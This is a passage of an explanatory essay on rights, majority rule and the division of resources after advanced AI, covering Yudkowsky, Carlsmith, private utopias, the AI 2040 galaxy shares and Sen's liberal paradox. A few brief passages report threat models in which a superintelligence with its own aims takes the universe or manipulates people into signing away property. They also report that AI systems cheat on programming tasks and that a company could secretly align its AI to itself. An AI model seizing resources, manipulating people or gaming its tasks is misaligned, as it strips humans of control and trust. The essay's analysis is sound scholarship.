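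When a correspondent said he was uncomfortable with a procedure that could coerce people, Yudkowsky agreed that it could. If 80% of humanity formed one coherent bloc, it might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, which he called "a real possibility". He still refused to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure, because the programmers would then be making that choice for the whole species. He thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

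Yudkowsky gives another reason for not starting from individuals. An AI that served each person's volition separately would need rules about who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. No individual's volition could change those rules, so the programmers would have to get them right the first time. For example, a six-month-old baby may have no wish to become an adult, and an AI that followed only the baby's wishes might turn it into an extremely capable baby. Yudkowsky concludes that humanity can move from a collective procedure to an individual one but not the other way round.

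This is a good argument against fixing a list of rights at the start, but the asymmetry is weaker than Yudkowsky makes it, because a collective procedure can also have irreversible results. A bloc of 80% that excluded the rest from the next round would not have to let them back in. Yudkowsky also guesses that the first procedure will lead to a system with a built-in bill of rights, perhaps one that binds every later system even if people change their minds.

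The procedure also involves no actual collective agreement, because the AI predicts what people would decide instead of having them vote, deliberate or consent. Rawls's hypothetical contract is limited as a substitute for consent for the same reason. Yudkowsky himself says that the result would have no moral authority and that he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to fit it. He thinks of it as emergency help that might give humanity time to grow up. This makes the proposal more modest, but it does not explain why a resident who objects to the help should have to accept it.

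### How small differences could grow large

Even people with similar values might want very different futures if one of them had enough power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the reasoning in the essay *An even deeper atheism*. Two sets of values may agree about ordinary choices because people formed both by thinking about ordinary choices. A superintelligence seeking the best possible world would search a far larger range of possibilities, including arrangements of matter that no one has ever considered. The two sets of values may not agree about these possibilities, so the best world according to one could be almost worthless according to the other.

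Carlsmith borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But taken to the extreme, utilitarianism might recommend filling the universe with rats on heroin, and the religious view might have everybody singing hymns forever in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Even closely related views can disagree at the extreme. Negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, could happily work for the same charity as classical utilitarians, but with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would create bliss everywhere and the negative ones might prefer a universe with nobody in it.

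Yudkowsky used this kind of reasoning to argue that an AI with slightly wrong values would be a disaster. The standard example is an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Carlsmith points out that the reasoning, as stated, also applies to people. If any small difference in values is enough for disaster, people should fear one another's ideal worlds too. A person should even fear her own future self, since falling in love or reading a book might change her values slightly, and she would have to become dictator at once, before that happened.

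He says the reasoning pushes people toward this view, but he doesn't endorse it. He says the argument isn't conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement between similar values breaks down. He also thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maker would. Some differences clearly stay small. Two people who each want a garden and don't care what lies beyond it can have almost any values without ruining the world for each other.

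*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* challenges the premise about extreme optimisation more directly. Developers don't need to give AI long-term goals that people would be happy to see it pursue as hard as possible. An AI that runs the city's water supply and stops when told to can have a slightly odd idea of a good future without doing much harm. The worry about small differences is therefore much stronger against a plan that gives one system control of the whole future. It applies even to Yudkowsky's plan, because a small error in extrapolating people's wishes would leave the AI with slightly wrong values. His safeguards are meant to catch such errors, but they would have to work before the AI became impossible to stop.

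Carlsmith argues that people have never shared exactly the same values, and that they live together partly because checks and balances keep anyone from gaining absolute power, so they never find out what their neighbours would do with it.

### Boundaries between people who disagree

In a companion essay, *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who love paperclips, spend their spare money on them and keep boxes of them in their living rooms. ("Clippy" is a nickname for a hypothetical AI that turns everything into paperclips.) Hardly anyone would think the police should stop these people. A liberal, in the philosophical sense, leaves them alone as long as they aren't breaking the law or hurting anybody.

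Carlsmith calls a preference about what other people do in their own space a "meddling preference". This resembles Dworkin's external preference, but Carlsmith doesn't ask governments to leave such preferences out of the count. He allows people to have them and to compete for resources, but thinks disliking someone's hobby doesn't justify using force against her. If people treat more differences in values as grounds for coercion, there will be more coercion, unless everybody comes to have the same values.

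People who want different futures can keep to the same rules about violence, property and consent, so respecting boundaries requires much less agreement than sharing a goal. Carlsmith adds that secure boundaries have the practical benefit of saving resources that people would otherwise use in conflict. That benefit is greatest when the parties have roughly comparable power, and it could shrink if AI deprives citizens of their leverage. He expects there may be important periods on the way to very advanced AI when humans and AI systems are still evenly enough matched to benefit from cooperating.

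If memory belongs to the private domain, the 100 are in much the same position as the paperclip lovers, and the 900 have a meddling preference. But Carlsmith does not claim to have a settled account of what belongs to whom, and he denies that liberalism is neutral, since drawing the boundaries already requires taking a moral stand.

Carlsmith also asks who should be included. Yudkowsky's procedure consults only humans. If people already share the world with AI systems that are moral patients, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake, Carlsmith thinks such a procedure should plausibly include them. Someone might exclude them because their values would make the future worse from a human point of view, but that reason would also exclude many humans.

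The paperclip lovers become a harder case if they are unusually productive. Suppose they gradually and lawfully acquire most of the world's wealth and influence. Everyone else keeps a large and secure space, but nearly all the resources of the future go into paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, though a different kind of wrong from killing people and taking what they own. Joy, love and even consciousness could disappear from the world without anyone's rights being violated. Boundaries protect people who care about these things, but the things will last only if someone still cares about them and has enough resources to sustain them.

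### Technology that protects boundaries

Freedom and welfare usually go together. Ending slavery, for example, made people both freer and much better off. But if someone had enough power to remake a whole society, the arrangement that scored highest on their measure of welfare might leave no room for anyone who wanted to live differently. AI could give some people this power before it gives others a way to protect themselves from it, though people can make some boundaries easier to defend by choosing which technologies to develop.

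People who value freedom therefore have a reason to speed up protective technology. Encryption is the best example, since encrypting a message takes almost no effort and breaking good encryption can take longer than anyone will wait. Vaccines and cleaner indoor air protect people against germs released by others. An AI that runs on a resident's own computer could advise her about a memory edit without telling the council. None of these tools is enough by itself. Encryption does not help a resident much if the police can threaten her until she gives up the password.

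This approach has serious limits, and better engineering would remove only some of them. Technology can protect a person's boundaries, but somebody has to decide where they lie, and that is often unclear. If two friends were in the same car accident and one erases her memory of it, the other loses the only person who remembers it with her. Taxes are another example. Carlsmith asks whether the city may tax rich paperclip lovers to help a large number of poor people who would rather have staples.

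Carlsmith says that nobody may torture a child at home with the blinds drawn, and that the same should apply to torturing a digital mind on a home computer. But the encryption that hides a resident's diary from the council would also hide the torture. If the city can inspect every computer to prevent such torture, it can also read the diaries. Inspection tools that report only certain crimes might help, provided people can agree on the list of crimes and trust whoever maintains it.

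The proper limits of individual rights change as technology does. Unlimited private computing power is fairly harmless until a computer can run a mind that suffers. A payment system outside any government's control can help people whose national currency is collapsing, but an AI could also use it to bribe officials. A city that fixed its list of rights before such inventions might protect the wrong things, but making the list easy to revise would let the 900 remove the right to edit memories.

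Rights also need an enforcer. If no one can overpower the strongest gang, residents have only the rights it allows them. An enforcer strong enough to stop the gang is also dangerous, and anybody who wants power will try to capture it. Elections reduce this danger because they let people dismiss the enforcer without fighting it, so the protection of individual rights may depend on a form of majority decision.

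Finally, free competition can undermine freedom. The people and organisations best at acquiring power may not have the best aims. Carlsmith stipulates that his paperclip lovers go on respecting everyone's boundaries after they become dominant, but nobody could be sure of that in a real city. Preventing any group from becoming dominant would restrict what people may do with their own property, but without that restriction one group may eventually be strong enough to ignore everybody else's rights.

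### When sharing beats winning

A simple calculation shows when incompatible groups do better by dividing the world than by fighting over it. Suppose one group wants a world of monasteries, another wants a world of carnivals, and they share 1,000 units of resources. Each group values a share of *x* units at √*x*, so each additional unit matters less to it than the last.

If one group takes everything, it gets √1,000, or about 31.6, and the other gets 0. If they split the resources equally, each gets √500, or about 22.4, for a total of 44.7. This is the highest possible total, because moving a unit from the larger share to the smaller one adds more than it takes away.

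The equal split has an advantage that doesn't depend on adding up the two groups' values, which anyone persuaded by the separateness of persons may object to doing. A group with an even chance of winning a fight for everything has an expected value of 15.8, compared with 22.4 from sharing. Fighting would look better only if the group's chance of winning were above about 71%.

All of this depends on diminishing returns. If a group values every unit equally, an even chance of winning all 1,000 units is worth 500, the same as splitting them, so the group would fight whenever the odds were slightly in its favour. The paperclip lovers might be like this, if twice as many paperclips are twice as good. But even they have a reason to share if fighting destroys resources. If a war destroyed 200 units, an even chance of winning the remaining 800 would be worth only 400, compared with 500 from splitting.

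Diminishing returns are not enough to make sharing worthwhile if the groups can't stand each other. Suppose each group also loses √*y* when the other has *y* units, because the monks hate the thought of carnivals anywhere and the dancers feel the same about monasteries. An equal split then leaves both groups at 0. If one group takes everything, it ends up at 31.6 and the other at −31.6, so the total is also 0. Sharing no longer raises the total, and a group with better than even odds of winning would rather fight. Boundaries therefore most benefit people who care mostly about what happens on their own side, which is already a fairly liberal preference.

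The calculation also divides resources between groups, not individuals. A young monk who would rather dance gains nothing from it unless he can leave his group or each person gets a separate share, as in proposals for private utopias.

### Does rejecting a single goal put rights before democracy?

Even if nobody should give a powerful AI a single goal for the whole world, it does not follow that individual rights must come before democracy, because a democracy can reject a single goal too. The city's voters could fund both monasteries and carnivals, change the budget every year and dismiss a government that tried to devote everything to one of them. They could adopt the equal split of the 1,000 units by majority vote. The city could also ban memory editing without maximising anything, because a council with dozens of conflicting aims can still pass an oppressive law.

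A charter of rights can also become an AI's single goal. An AI told to minimise rights violations would be following Nozick's "utilitarianism of rights", and it would have a reason to watch everyone all the time. Treating rights as side constraints avoids this problem, but small errors can still be dangerous. If the charter forbids interfering with another person's mind, and the AI defines "interference" slightly too broadly, it might stop friends from arguing. A mistake in a constraint is probably less dangerous than a mistake in a goal, because the AI doesn't try to remake the world to fit a constraint. But if Yudkowsky is right that he would get three out of ten rights wrong, people need a way to correct the list, and correcting a list that applies to everyone is a collective decision.

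Getting from "no single goal" to "rights before democracy" requires showing that majorities with advanced AI are more likely to cross important boundaries than the people who write and enforce a charter are to draw them badly. The argument about small differences in values does not show this. The 100 can point out that their own majority wants to cross a boundary, and that AI could make its ban inescapable. The 900 can reply that a court or an AI with the final say over the charter would also be inescapable, and that nobody could vote it out.

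The risk of irreversible mistakes gives the 100 a better argument. If nobody knows which values would survive further reflection, the city should be reluctant to make decisions that prevent people from reflecting or from acting on what they conclude. This argument counts strongly against a permanent ban enforced by an AI that no later council can overrule, but much less against a ban that expires in two years unless the residents renew it.

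## What would a society built on individual rights look like?

A resident who objects even to a two-year ban could move away, if another city would take her. Robert Nozick imagined a society based on that possibility in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. People thinking about advanced AI have since gone further, proposing to give each person a separate world, guarantee everyone twelve rights wherever they live, and divide the reachable universe into shares that people can sell.

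### Many communities under one minimal state

Nozick starts with a thought experiment in which you can create any world by describing it. Everyone in it has the same power, so they can leave for worlds of their own. If you make yourself emperor, your subjects will leave and create a similar world without an emperor. A world is stable only if nobody in it can think of another world they would rather live in and whose inhabitants would choose to stay. Nozick concludes that in a stable world no member can take more from the others than his presence gives them, because otherwise they would be better off recreating the world without him.

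Real people can't do this, and he thought the closest alternative was many communities that anyone may found, join or leave. He gave a long list of people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Frank Sinatra, and asked whether any single way of life would be best for all of them. Communities may try out their ideals on willing members but may not force them on outsiders. Although the framework around them is libertarian, they can be very strict internally. A commune can abolish private property, and a religious town can forbid memory editing.

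The minimal state stops communities from invading one another, settles their disputes and protects each person's right to leave. In the city of 1,000, the 900 can have a town that bans memory editing and the 100 can have one that allows it. Whether the 100 have to move depends on who owns the property. If they own their homes outright, the 900 may not impose a ban on them by vote. If a founding association owns the land and every lease forbids memory editing, a resident who wants an edit has to leave, and she is no better off than under a ban.

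Nozick also saw that a right to leave means little to children who don't know what else exists. He thought someone must make sure they find out. But some parents will have moved to a strict town partly to keep their children from finding out, and it isn't obvious how a minimal state could overrule them.

### A private utopia for every person

People with unusual tastes may not find a community that suits them. An aligned AI, meaning one that reliably does what the people it serves want, could build a separate utopia for every living person, as isolated from the others as that person wanted. People who wanted the same utopia could share one, and the AI could create new inhabitants for anyone who wanted company. Nobody could put a copy of an existing person in their utopia without that person's consent, and the AI would enforce all these rules. Owners would hardly need a right of exit, since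 they would never have to enter anyone else's utopia, but the inhabitants the AI creates might need one badly.

The AI alignment researcher who proposed this meant it only as a lower bound, an outcome that any reasonable way of combining people's values should at least match. The motive was partly a fear that a majority would restrict private practices it finds disgusting. It seems better to tolerate distant things one disapproves of than to let other people control one's own life.

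Whether everyone really gets at least this much depends on how the AI combines their values. Suppose it mediates a bargain among the city's 1,000 residents, and everyone dies if they fail to agree. Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, selects the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains compared with dying. Now suppose 999 residents hate one notorious man and would each slightly enjoy his suffering. Let *s* run from 0, where they leave him alone, to 1, where his life is no better than death. His gain is 1 − *s*, and each of the others gains 1 + 0.01*s*, so their enjoyment is never worth more than 1% of their own lives. The AI then maximises

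(1 − *s*)(1 + 0.01*s*)⁹⁹⁹

which is largest when *s* is about 0.90. The man keeps a tenth of the good life he could have had. With a million neighbours instead of 999, he would keep about a hundredth of one per cent.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another standard bargaining rule, protects him much better. It gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could get. The man could get at most 1 and each of the others at most 1.01, so *s* is about 0.01, and everyone gets roughly 99% of their maximum. Even this rule can fail if some people could gain vastly more than others, or if a few would refuse almost anything. The AI might then have to exclude some people's demands, and nobody has found a principled way to choose which.

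A refinement called "denosing" deals with the meddling more directly. Let *u*(*x*, *z*, *y*) be how much a person values her own experiences *x*, other people's experiences *z* and the rest of the world *y*. The AI replaces this with the maximum of *u*(*x*, *z*′, *y*) over every possible *z*′, as if everyone else's experiences were already exactly as she wants them. It then negotiates a first bargain using these adjusted values. The outcome becomes the fallback for a second bargain, in which people's full preferences count but nobody has to accept less than the fallback gives them.

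If the 900 object only to what goes on in other people's heads, the 100 get their memory edits in the first bargain. In the second, the 900 may offer the 100 something in exchange for giving up the edits. Ronald Dworkin wanted governments to ignore external preferences altogether, but this procedure lets people act on them by making offers.

All of this assumes that the AI knows what people want, and people have a reason to mislead it. A resident who would merely dislike an outcome can rule it out by claiming that it would be worse than death. Giving everyone an AI lawyer would stop clever residents from outmanoeuvring the rest, but the lawyers would have the same reason to exaggerate. If enough of them did, there might be no acceptable outcome left. The AI could rely instead on what people said and did before they knew it would be watching, though that may not be enough evidence.

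### Twelve principles of human dignity

A short manifesto that Owen Cotton-Barratt reviews in *Human Dignity* guarantees medical care and education, which Nozick's minimal state does not. The manifesto grew out of a May 2025 workshop where David Dalrymple suggested protecting a simple set of rights. The AI model Claude wrote much of the wording.

Five of the twelve principles protect the person: bodily integrity, mental integrity, freedom from deception, privacy of thought, and possessions that form "an extension of self". Four concern wellbeing: material security, health care, education and community. The remaining three protect choices that have real consequences, "technological self-determination", and traditional liberties such as free speech and movement.

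The 100 can appeal to several of these. The principle of mental integrity prohibits altering people's memories without their consent, so it doesn't forbid voluntary edits. But technological self-determination belongs to "every person and community", so the 900 can claim it too, as a community. Cotton-Barratt notes this tension and suggests that people may choose whatever they like, although some choices may be incompatible with staying in some communities. He finds this uncomfortable but possibly the best option available. A resident who had the edit could then lose her home, as in a Nozickian town with strict leases.

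Several of the principles would need a powerful enforcer, but the principles don't include one. Protecting everyone from deception, for example, would take systems that check what people hear and read, and Cotton-Barratt worries that if some interest group took control of those systems, there might be no good way to escape. He also asks whether the property principle covers all of a trillionaire's assets and puts them beyond taxation, which was presumably not the intention. Even the traditional liberties could be evaded. The manifesto rules out "unnecessary" detention, and an autocrat could comply by releasing prisoners and monitoring them so closely that they could never break another law.

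The best argument for the manifesto is that its demands are so modest. A guaranteed minimum might be cheap in a very rich world, and people who disagree about what to do with the universe could still support it. Cotton-Barratt adds that future people could work out the details themselves, but that an early promise might make today's rivals less afraid of one another and more willing to cooperate.

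### A share of the universe

The most ambitious of these designs, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, addresses what to do with the universe. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published the scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to control AI development jointly and delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the AIs first take over what he calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. People still make day-to-day policy, but an aligned AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them in a coup. The team put its ideas about space into an epilogue and a supplement because it worried that policymakers in Washington would balk at auctions for galaxies.

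The AI 2040 epilogue combines universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture, with property in space. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* accepts the rights but criticizes the property rules. By its account, the epilogue would distribute claims to space broadly and let people trade them for assets on Earth. One variant reserves 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically.

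Enforcement is difficult at these distances. If one galaxy's rulers conquered another, their neighbours might not hear of it for millions of years. The supplement suggests that every probe sent to another star carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligence that stops the colony from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea. The nightwatchman would remain stronger than anyone else in its star system, inspect how people used computers and heavy industry, and let no probe leave without a copy of itself on board. Otherwise the inhabitants would govern themselves. Taxes for public goods are optional in this version. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a similar guardian much sooner, as the main element of a treaty between the United States and China. The worry is that a single body with a monopoly on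 force comes very close to a world dictatorship, even if its duties are few.

The plan is vaguest about the right of exit. In the Alignment Forum's discussion of *AI 2040*, a defender of the epilogue says that it doesn't specify such a right but that a society could add one. Nozick's question of "exit to where?" also applies, since a person who wants to leave a star system needs a ship, a destination that will admit her and a nightwatchman that will let her go.

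### Should people be able to sell their shares?

There may be around 20 billion galaxies' worth of matter within reach, or about 2.5 galaxies for each of the 8 billion people alive. If together they were worth as much as everything people now own, roughly $500 trillion, each galaxy would sell for $25,000. This is a very loose estimate, but it shows how someone who needed money for a house might sell a galaxy.

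Suppose each of the city's 1,000 residents receives one share, and 200 of them freely sell theirs to the same resident. She now has 201 shares, 799 people have one each, and 200 have none. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* argues that this matters more than ordinary inequality, because usable energy can power computers, and minds that run on computers can live longer with more computing power. On this view, the buyer could live about 201 times as long as a neighbour with one share, whereas owning 201 mansions isn't much better than owning a few. The essay compares the plan to Russia's privatisation after the Soviet collapse, when ordinary people received vouchers for state companies, many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled the companies.

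A sceptical reader in the Alignment Forum discussion replied that most people would never sell. Each share is so valuable that there may not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority, even among those who don't much care about space. That may be right, but the buyer in the city needed only a fifth of her neighbours to sell.

The essay's main remedy is to make the shares inalienable, so no one can sell them, borrow against them or lease them out for a thousand years. This would prevent some trades that both sides want. The essay answers that the law already forbids people to sell their organs, their Social Security benefits or themselves. Nozick wouldn't have accepted the comparison, since he believed a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. Supporters of *AI 2040* can't give his answer, because their own universal rights forbid slavery. They can reply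 that someone who sells a galaxy keeps all her other rights, unlike a slave. This reply seems good for most of a share but poor for the part she needs to survive, so a city might forbid the sale of that part and let people trade the rest.

Even a strict ban would be hard to define. According to the essay, people would use distant property by mining it and sending the output home. If an owner may sell this year's output, she can presumably promise next year's too, and a promise of the next thousand years' output is effectively a lease.

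Another remedy is to allocate space in stages. The supplement mentions distributing 10% of resources now, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium. If sales remain unrestricted, though, this only delays the problem. If the same 200 residents sell at every stage, the buyer still ends up with 201 times as much as her neighbours. Stages help if people who regret selling early stop selling, or if the city changes the rules between rounds.

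*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* would allocate the first 1,000 light-years now and leave each further shell of 1,000 light-years to a future competition or civic process, so that the rules can change between rounds. If stars were spread evenly, the first allocation would cover a thousandth of those within 10,000 light-years, leaving nearly all of them unallocated. But early owners would start the later competitions with an advantage. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* predicts that whoever can spend the most on computing power will have greater cognitive abilities than anyone else. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* accepts that later rounds would need some adjustment to keep them fair, and points out that people can fix a flawed rule before the next round.

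A permanent allocation would also affect how people behave before it happens. If people expect to keep forever whatever they hold when superintelligence arrives, they have a reason to grab as much as possible and to resist safety measures that might delay their gains. The supplement warns of a similar problem if people expect to divide the future by bargaining power, and its critic argues that tradable shares would bring that problem back. A commenter on the same essay is more hopeful about ordinary redistribution, arguing that many people tolerate inequality because they think it rewards work or because they hope to be rich one day, and that both reasons disappear once AI does all the work.

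### Would anyone respect the shares?

This dispute may be pointless. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that property rights are entries in government databases and last only as long as someone powerful enforces them. The Aztecs had more gold than the Spanish who conquered them. A superintelligence would be stronger than any government, and if it had aims of its own, it would probably keep the universe for itself. It might even do so legally, by persuading people to sign their property away. Several superintelligences might respect one another's property without respecting people's, just as people respect one another's property but ignore the territory that dogs mark out on trees. A benevolent AI would also have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it arrived.

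Scott Alexander agrees that nobody gets anything if the AI is misaligned, but he argues that if it is aligned, property could survive, as one possibility among many. AI companies today try to make their systems follow written specifications, under which an AI should serve its users and obey the law, not redistribute the world's wealth. If that approach succeeds, the post-AI economy could grow out of the present one. Alexander also doubts that a chief executive could secretly reprogram the AI to serve himself, because that would require an alignment team both highly competent and willing to betray everyone else.

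Alexander's critics reply that a company as a whole could align its AI to its own interests and lie about it, and that systems which cheat on programming tasks haven't really absorbed their specifications. Alexander concedes that no existing form of alignment holds up in every situation. He argues only that if people survive, they will have found one that does, and that it may well be this one.

*On Owning Galaxies* gives a reason not to rely on property in particular, but it doesn't give a reason to prefer majority rule, since an AI that ignores title deeds can also ignore election results. If the AI obeys the law, as Alexander imagines, owners keep their galaxies only as long as legislatures let them, so their shares depend on a collective decision.

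A different approach is to give AIs a reason to keep the system going. *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue, as companies can, so that people and AIs would both lose by fighting. This works best if people have something to sell. In a discussion of the paper, one reader objects that in the long run a new AI on new hardware could do any job for less than a human needs to survive. Under standard trade theory, even a less productive partner has a comparative advantage in something, but the proceeds may not be enough to live on. People who owned galaxies could live on rent instead of wages, but only if the AIs preferred paying rent to taking the galaxies.

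### Harm inside a private world

If property does survive, owners could do terrible things with it. The people most at risk in a private utopia are probably those the AI creates to live there. Much of what people enjoy is status, and a solitary owner can't outrank his real neighbours, but he could ask the AI to create inferiors for him to dominate. The researcher behind the proposal admitted that this could be bad but still preferred it to human extinction, which is a weak argument in its favour.

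The rule against copying existing people without their consent helps a little. An owner might still ask for an experience so detailed that it contained his enemy's suffering. The AI could satisfy him with a convincing performance in which nobody suffers, unless he also demanded proof that the suffering was real. The rule doesn't protect newly created people who resemble nobody. The bargain excludes them too, because it includes only people alive when the AI starts work, so they are protected only if enough of those people care what happens to them.

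*AI 2040* does better here because its bans on torture and slavery also apply on private property. Readers in the Alignment Forum discussion still worry about owners who populate their region with worshippers or a harem, and about religious fanatics who control large parts of space. The defender of the epilogue answers that religions once fought constantly over who was right, and that "live and let live" has worked better than most other deals. Dogmatic settlers would probably change their views within a few hundred years anyway, though some might use AI to make their faith permanent, like the zealot MacAskill imagines. The defender thinks few people would do this, and suggests banning permanent commitments by people who don't understand what they are giving up.

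Exit rights have the same weakness, because a person designed to adore her owner will never ask to leave. Protecting her would take a rule about what kinds of people anyone may create, and none of the four designs has a clear one.

The bans also need definitions. The supplement says a superintelligence may have to think hard about where torture begins and what counts as a bad experience. One reader asks why the negotiators don't have AIs solve the rest of moral philosophy before dividing up space, if AIs can answer those questions. An author replies that handing such problems to the AIs is basically the right move, and that the team described specific rules to make the scenario concrete. He also grants that AIs may not become good at philosophy by default.

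Someone then has to look inside these private worlds, and Forethought accepts that its nightwatchmen may be incompatible with some ideas of freedom and privacy. It would keep their remit narrow and reserve the most thorough surveillance for dangers such as weapons that could destroy the universe. If engineers couldn't guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code, Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal. Also, if all the nightwatchmen are identical, one bug affects every colony, but using more designs raises the chance that at least one is faulty.

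Forethought wants legitimate authorities to be able to update the code, for instance when everyone votes to add a prohibition. Even a society built on individual rights would then have to decide who gets a vote.

### One resident and a thousand copies

Suppose the residents of the city become able to copy their minds onto computers, and one of them makes 1,000 copies of herself. If every person, including each copy, has one vote, she and her copies have 1,001 of the city's 2,000 votes. A rule requiring a two-thirds majority would only delay her until she had made 1,997 copies. The 100 could defeat the ban on memory editing in the same way. If each of them made nine copies, they would outnumber the 900 by 1,000 to 900.

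Other residents would anticipate this and copy themselves too. If all 1,000 made 1,000 copies each, each resident and their copies would together have the same share of the vote as before, but 1,001,000 people would be living on resources meant for 1,000.

Counting original shares removes the incentive. The city keeps the 1,000 votes it started with, and a person who copies herself divides her vote among the copies, so her group has one vote in 1,000 however large it grows. The same rule can apply to galaxies, so that a copier supports her copies from her own share. The private-utopia proposal works roughly like this, since it divides power among the people alive at the beginning, and later generations have only what those people choose to give them.

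The rule is harder to defend as time passes. A copy begins with the same memories and opinions as the original, but after 50 years she may have a different job, family and politics. She would still have 1/1,001 of a vote while her neighbour had a whole one. More than half of the city's population would control 0.1% of its votes, which looks much like the permanent underclass that critics of tradable shares fear. Residents who shared their votes with newcomers would also lose power relative to those who refused. If 900 of the original residents shared their votes equally with 9,000 newcomers and the other 100 kept theirs, each of the 100 would have 11 times as much voting power as anyone else.

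Some rights, such as protection from torture, can be given to every copy in full because one more holder takes nothing away from the others. But each new holder of votes or galaxies dilutes everyone else's share. The city could therefore give every copy full protections while allocating votes and resources by original shares. It might give copies a full vote after they had lived independently for some decades, much as children wait until they are adults. Copying would still add votes eventually, but slowly enough for the others to respond.

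The city would also have to define a copy. A reader of *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* objected that people could clone themselves to win later allocations of space, and its author suggested treating clones as a single entity. He added that forcibly aligning other offspring with oneself might violate their universal rights. But where memory editing is legal, the copier can change a few of each copy's memories and claim to have made 1,000 new people. The residents will disagree about how much she must change, and they can't settle it just by voting, because the result depends on who votes. If everyone votes according to their interests, all 2,000 would choose to count heads by 1,001 to 999, while the original 1,000 alone would choose to count shares by 999 to 1.

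## Can respecting everyone's rights leave everyone worse off?

Even if the city agrees on who counts as a resident and nobody ever violates anyone's rights again, the residents could end up with an outcome that every one of them likes less than another they could have had. The Pareto principle rules this out by requiring society to rank one outcome above another if everyone prefers it. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) proved that this principle conflicts with even a very small amount of individual liberty, although it seems the least controversial form of collective agreement because it applies only when nobody disagrees.

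### Sen's theorem

Sen considered rules that turn everyone's rankings of the possible outcomes into a ranking for society, and set three conditions:

- The rule works for any rankings that people happen to have (*unrestricted domain*).
- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, society ranks it higher (the Pareto principle).
- At least two people each have the final say over one pair of outcomes (*minimal liberalism*). If such a person prefers *x* to *y*, society ranks *x* above *y* whatever anyone else thinks, and if she prefers *y* to *x*, society ranks *y* above *x*.

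The pair should differ only in something private, such as whether she sleeps on her back or on her side. The third condition guarantees much less than any real bill of rights, but Sen proved that no rule can satisfy all three and always leave society with a best option.

In Amartya Sen's example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, a prude and a man later writers call Lewd. The prude's first choice is that nobody reads the book. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd's first choice is that the prude reads it, and his second is to read it himself. His last choice is that nobody reads it, which he thinks would be a waste.

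1. Whether Lewd reads is Lewd's business, and he prefers reading the book to leaving it unread. So society ranks "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads".
2. Whether the prude reads is the prude's business, and he prefers not to. So society ranks "nobody reads" above "the prude reads".
3. Both men prefer "the prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto principle society ranks "the prude reads" above "Lewd reads".

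The ranking goes round in a circle. Whichever outcome society chooses, it ranks another one higher.

The two men's pairs have an outcome in common ("nobody reads"), but the proof doesn't need one. Suppose one person has the final say over *x* and *y*, and another over *z* and *w*. The first ranks them *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*, and the second *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. Their rights put *x* above *y* and *z* above *w*. They agree that *y* is better than *z* and that *w* is better than *x*, so society has to rank *x* above *y*, *y* above *z*, *z* above *w* and *w* above *x*. Adding more people makes no difference if they happen to share those two preferences, and the first condition requires the rule to cope with that case. (If both people have the final say over the *same* pair, the rule breaks down as soon as they disagree.)

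Such a case could easily arise in the city. Suppose each of the two friends who were in the same car accident has the right to dull her own memory of it. Each gains 1 from dulling her own memory but loses 3 if her friend dulls hers.

| | Second friend keeps her memory | Second friend dulls it |
|---|---|---|
| **First friend keeps her memory** | 0 for each | −3 for the first, 1 for the second |
| **First friend dulls it** | 1 for the first, −3 for the second | −2 for each |

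Each friend is better off by 1 if she dulls her own memory, whatever the other does. So both do it and end up at −2, although both would have preferred to keep their memories and stay at 0. The 900 play no part in this result.

### Rights that people can waive

The obvious solution is for the friends to make a deal. The philosopher Allan Gibbard worked out a version of this in 1974, but he first showed that the problem was worse than it had seemed. If people have the final say over *everything* private, their rights can conflict even without the Pareto principle. For example, if one neighbour wants their front doors to match and the other wants them to differ, then whatever colours the doors are, one of them will want to repaint their own door and have the right to do so.

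Gibbard's remedy was to let people waive their rights. Roughly, a person gives up her claim to have *x* instead of *y* if insisting on *x* would lead, through other people's rights or a unanimous preference, to something she likes no better than *y*. The prude has a right not to read the book. If he uses it, Lewd will use his own right and read the book, which the prude likes less than reading it himself. So the prude waives his right, and society prefers the prude reading the book to Lewd reading it, and Lewd reading it to no one reading it. The friends also both waive their rights, and keep their memories. Gibbard proved that rights of this kind are always consistent with the Pareto principle.

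This gives up the guarantee that a right protects the person who has it. The prude would most like nobody to read the book and has a right not to read it, yet he ends up reading it. If he actually agreed to that, he has little to complain about. But Gibbard's rule infers the waiver from his preferences, which has the same weakness as hypothetical consent, because he may never have agreed. A person may want to keep a right even when giving it up would get him an outcome he prefers. He may think, for instance, that Lewd's reading is none of his business, however much he dislikes it.

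A real contract avoids that problem but needs enforcing. Once the friends have promised to keep their memories, each would still gain 1 by secretly breaking the promise. The clinic's AI could enforce the promise by refusing to treat either of them, which seems harmless. But enforcing the deal about the book would require somebody to make sure that Prude reads it and that Lewd doesn't get another copy. An AI could watch what both men read at home, but people have a private domain partly to prevent that kind of monitoring.

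Waivers also require rights that people can trade. A city that made shares in the galaxies inalienable would block some deals that everyone wanted.

### Ignoring what people want for each other

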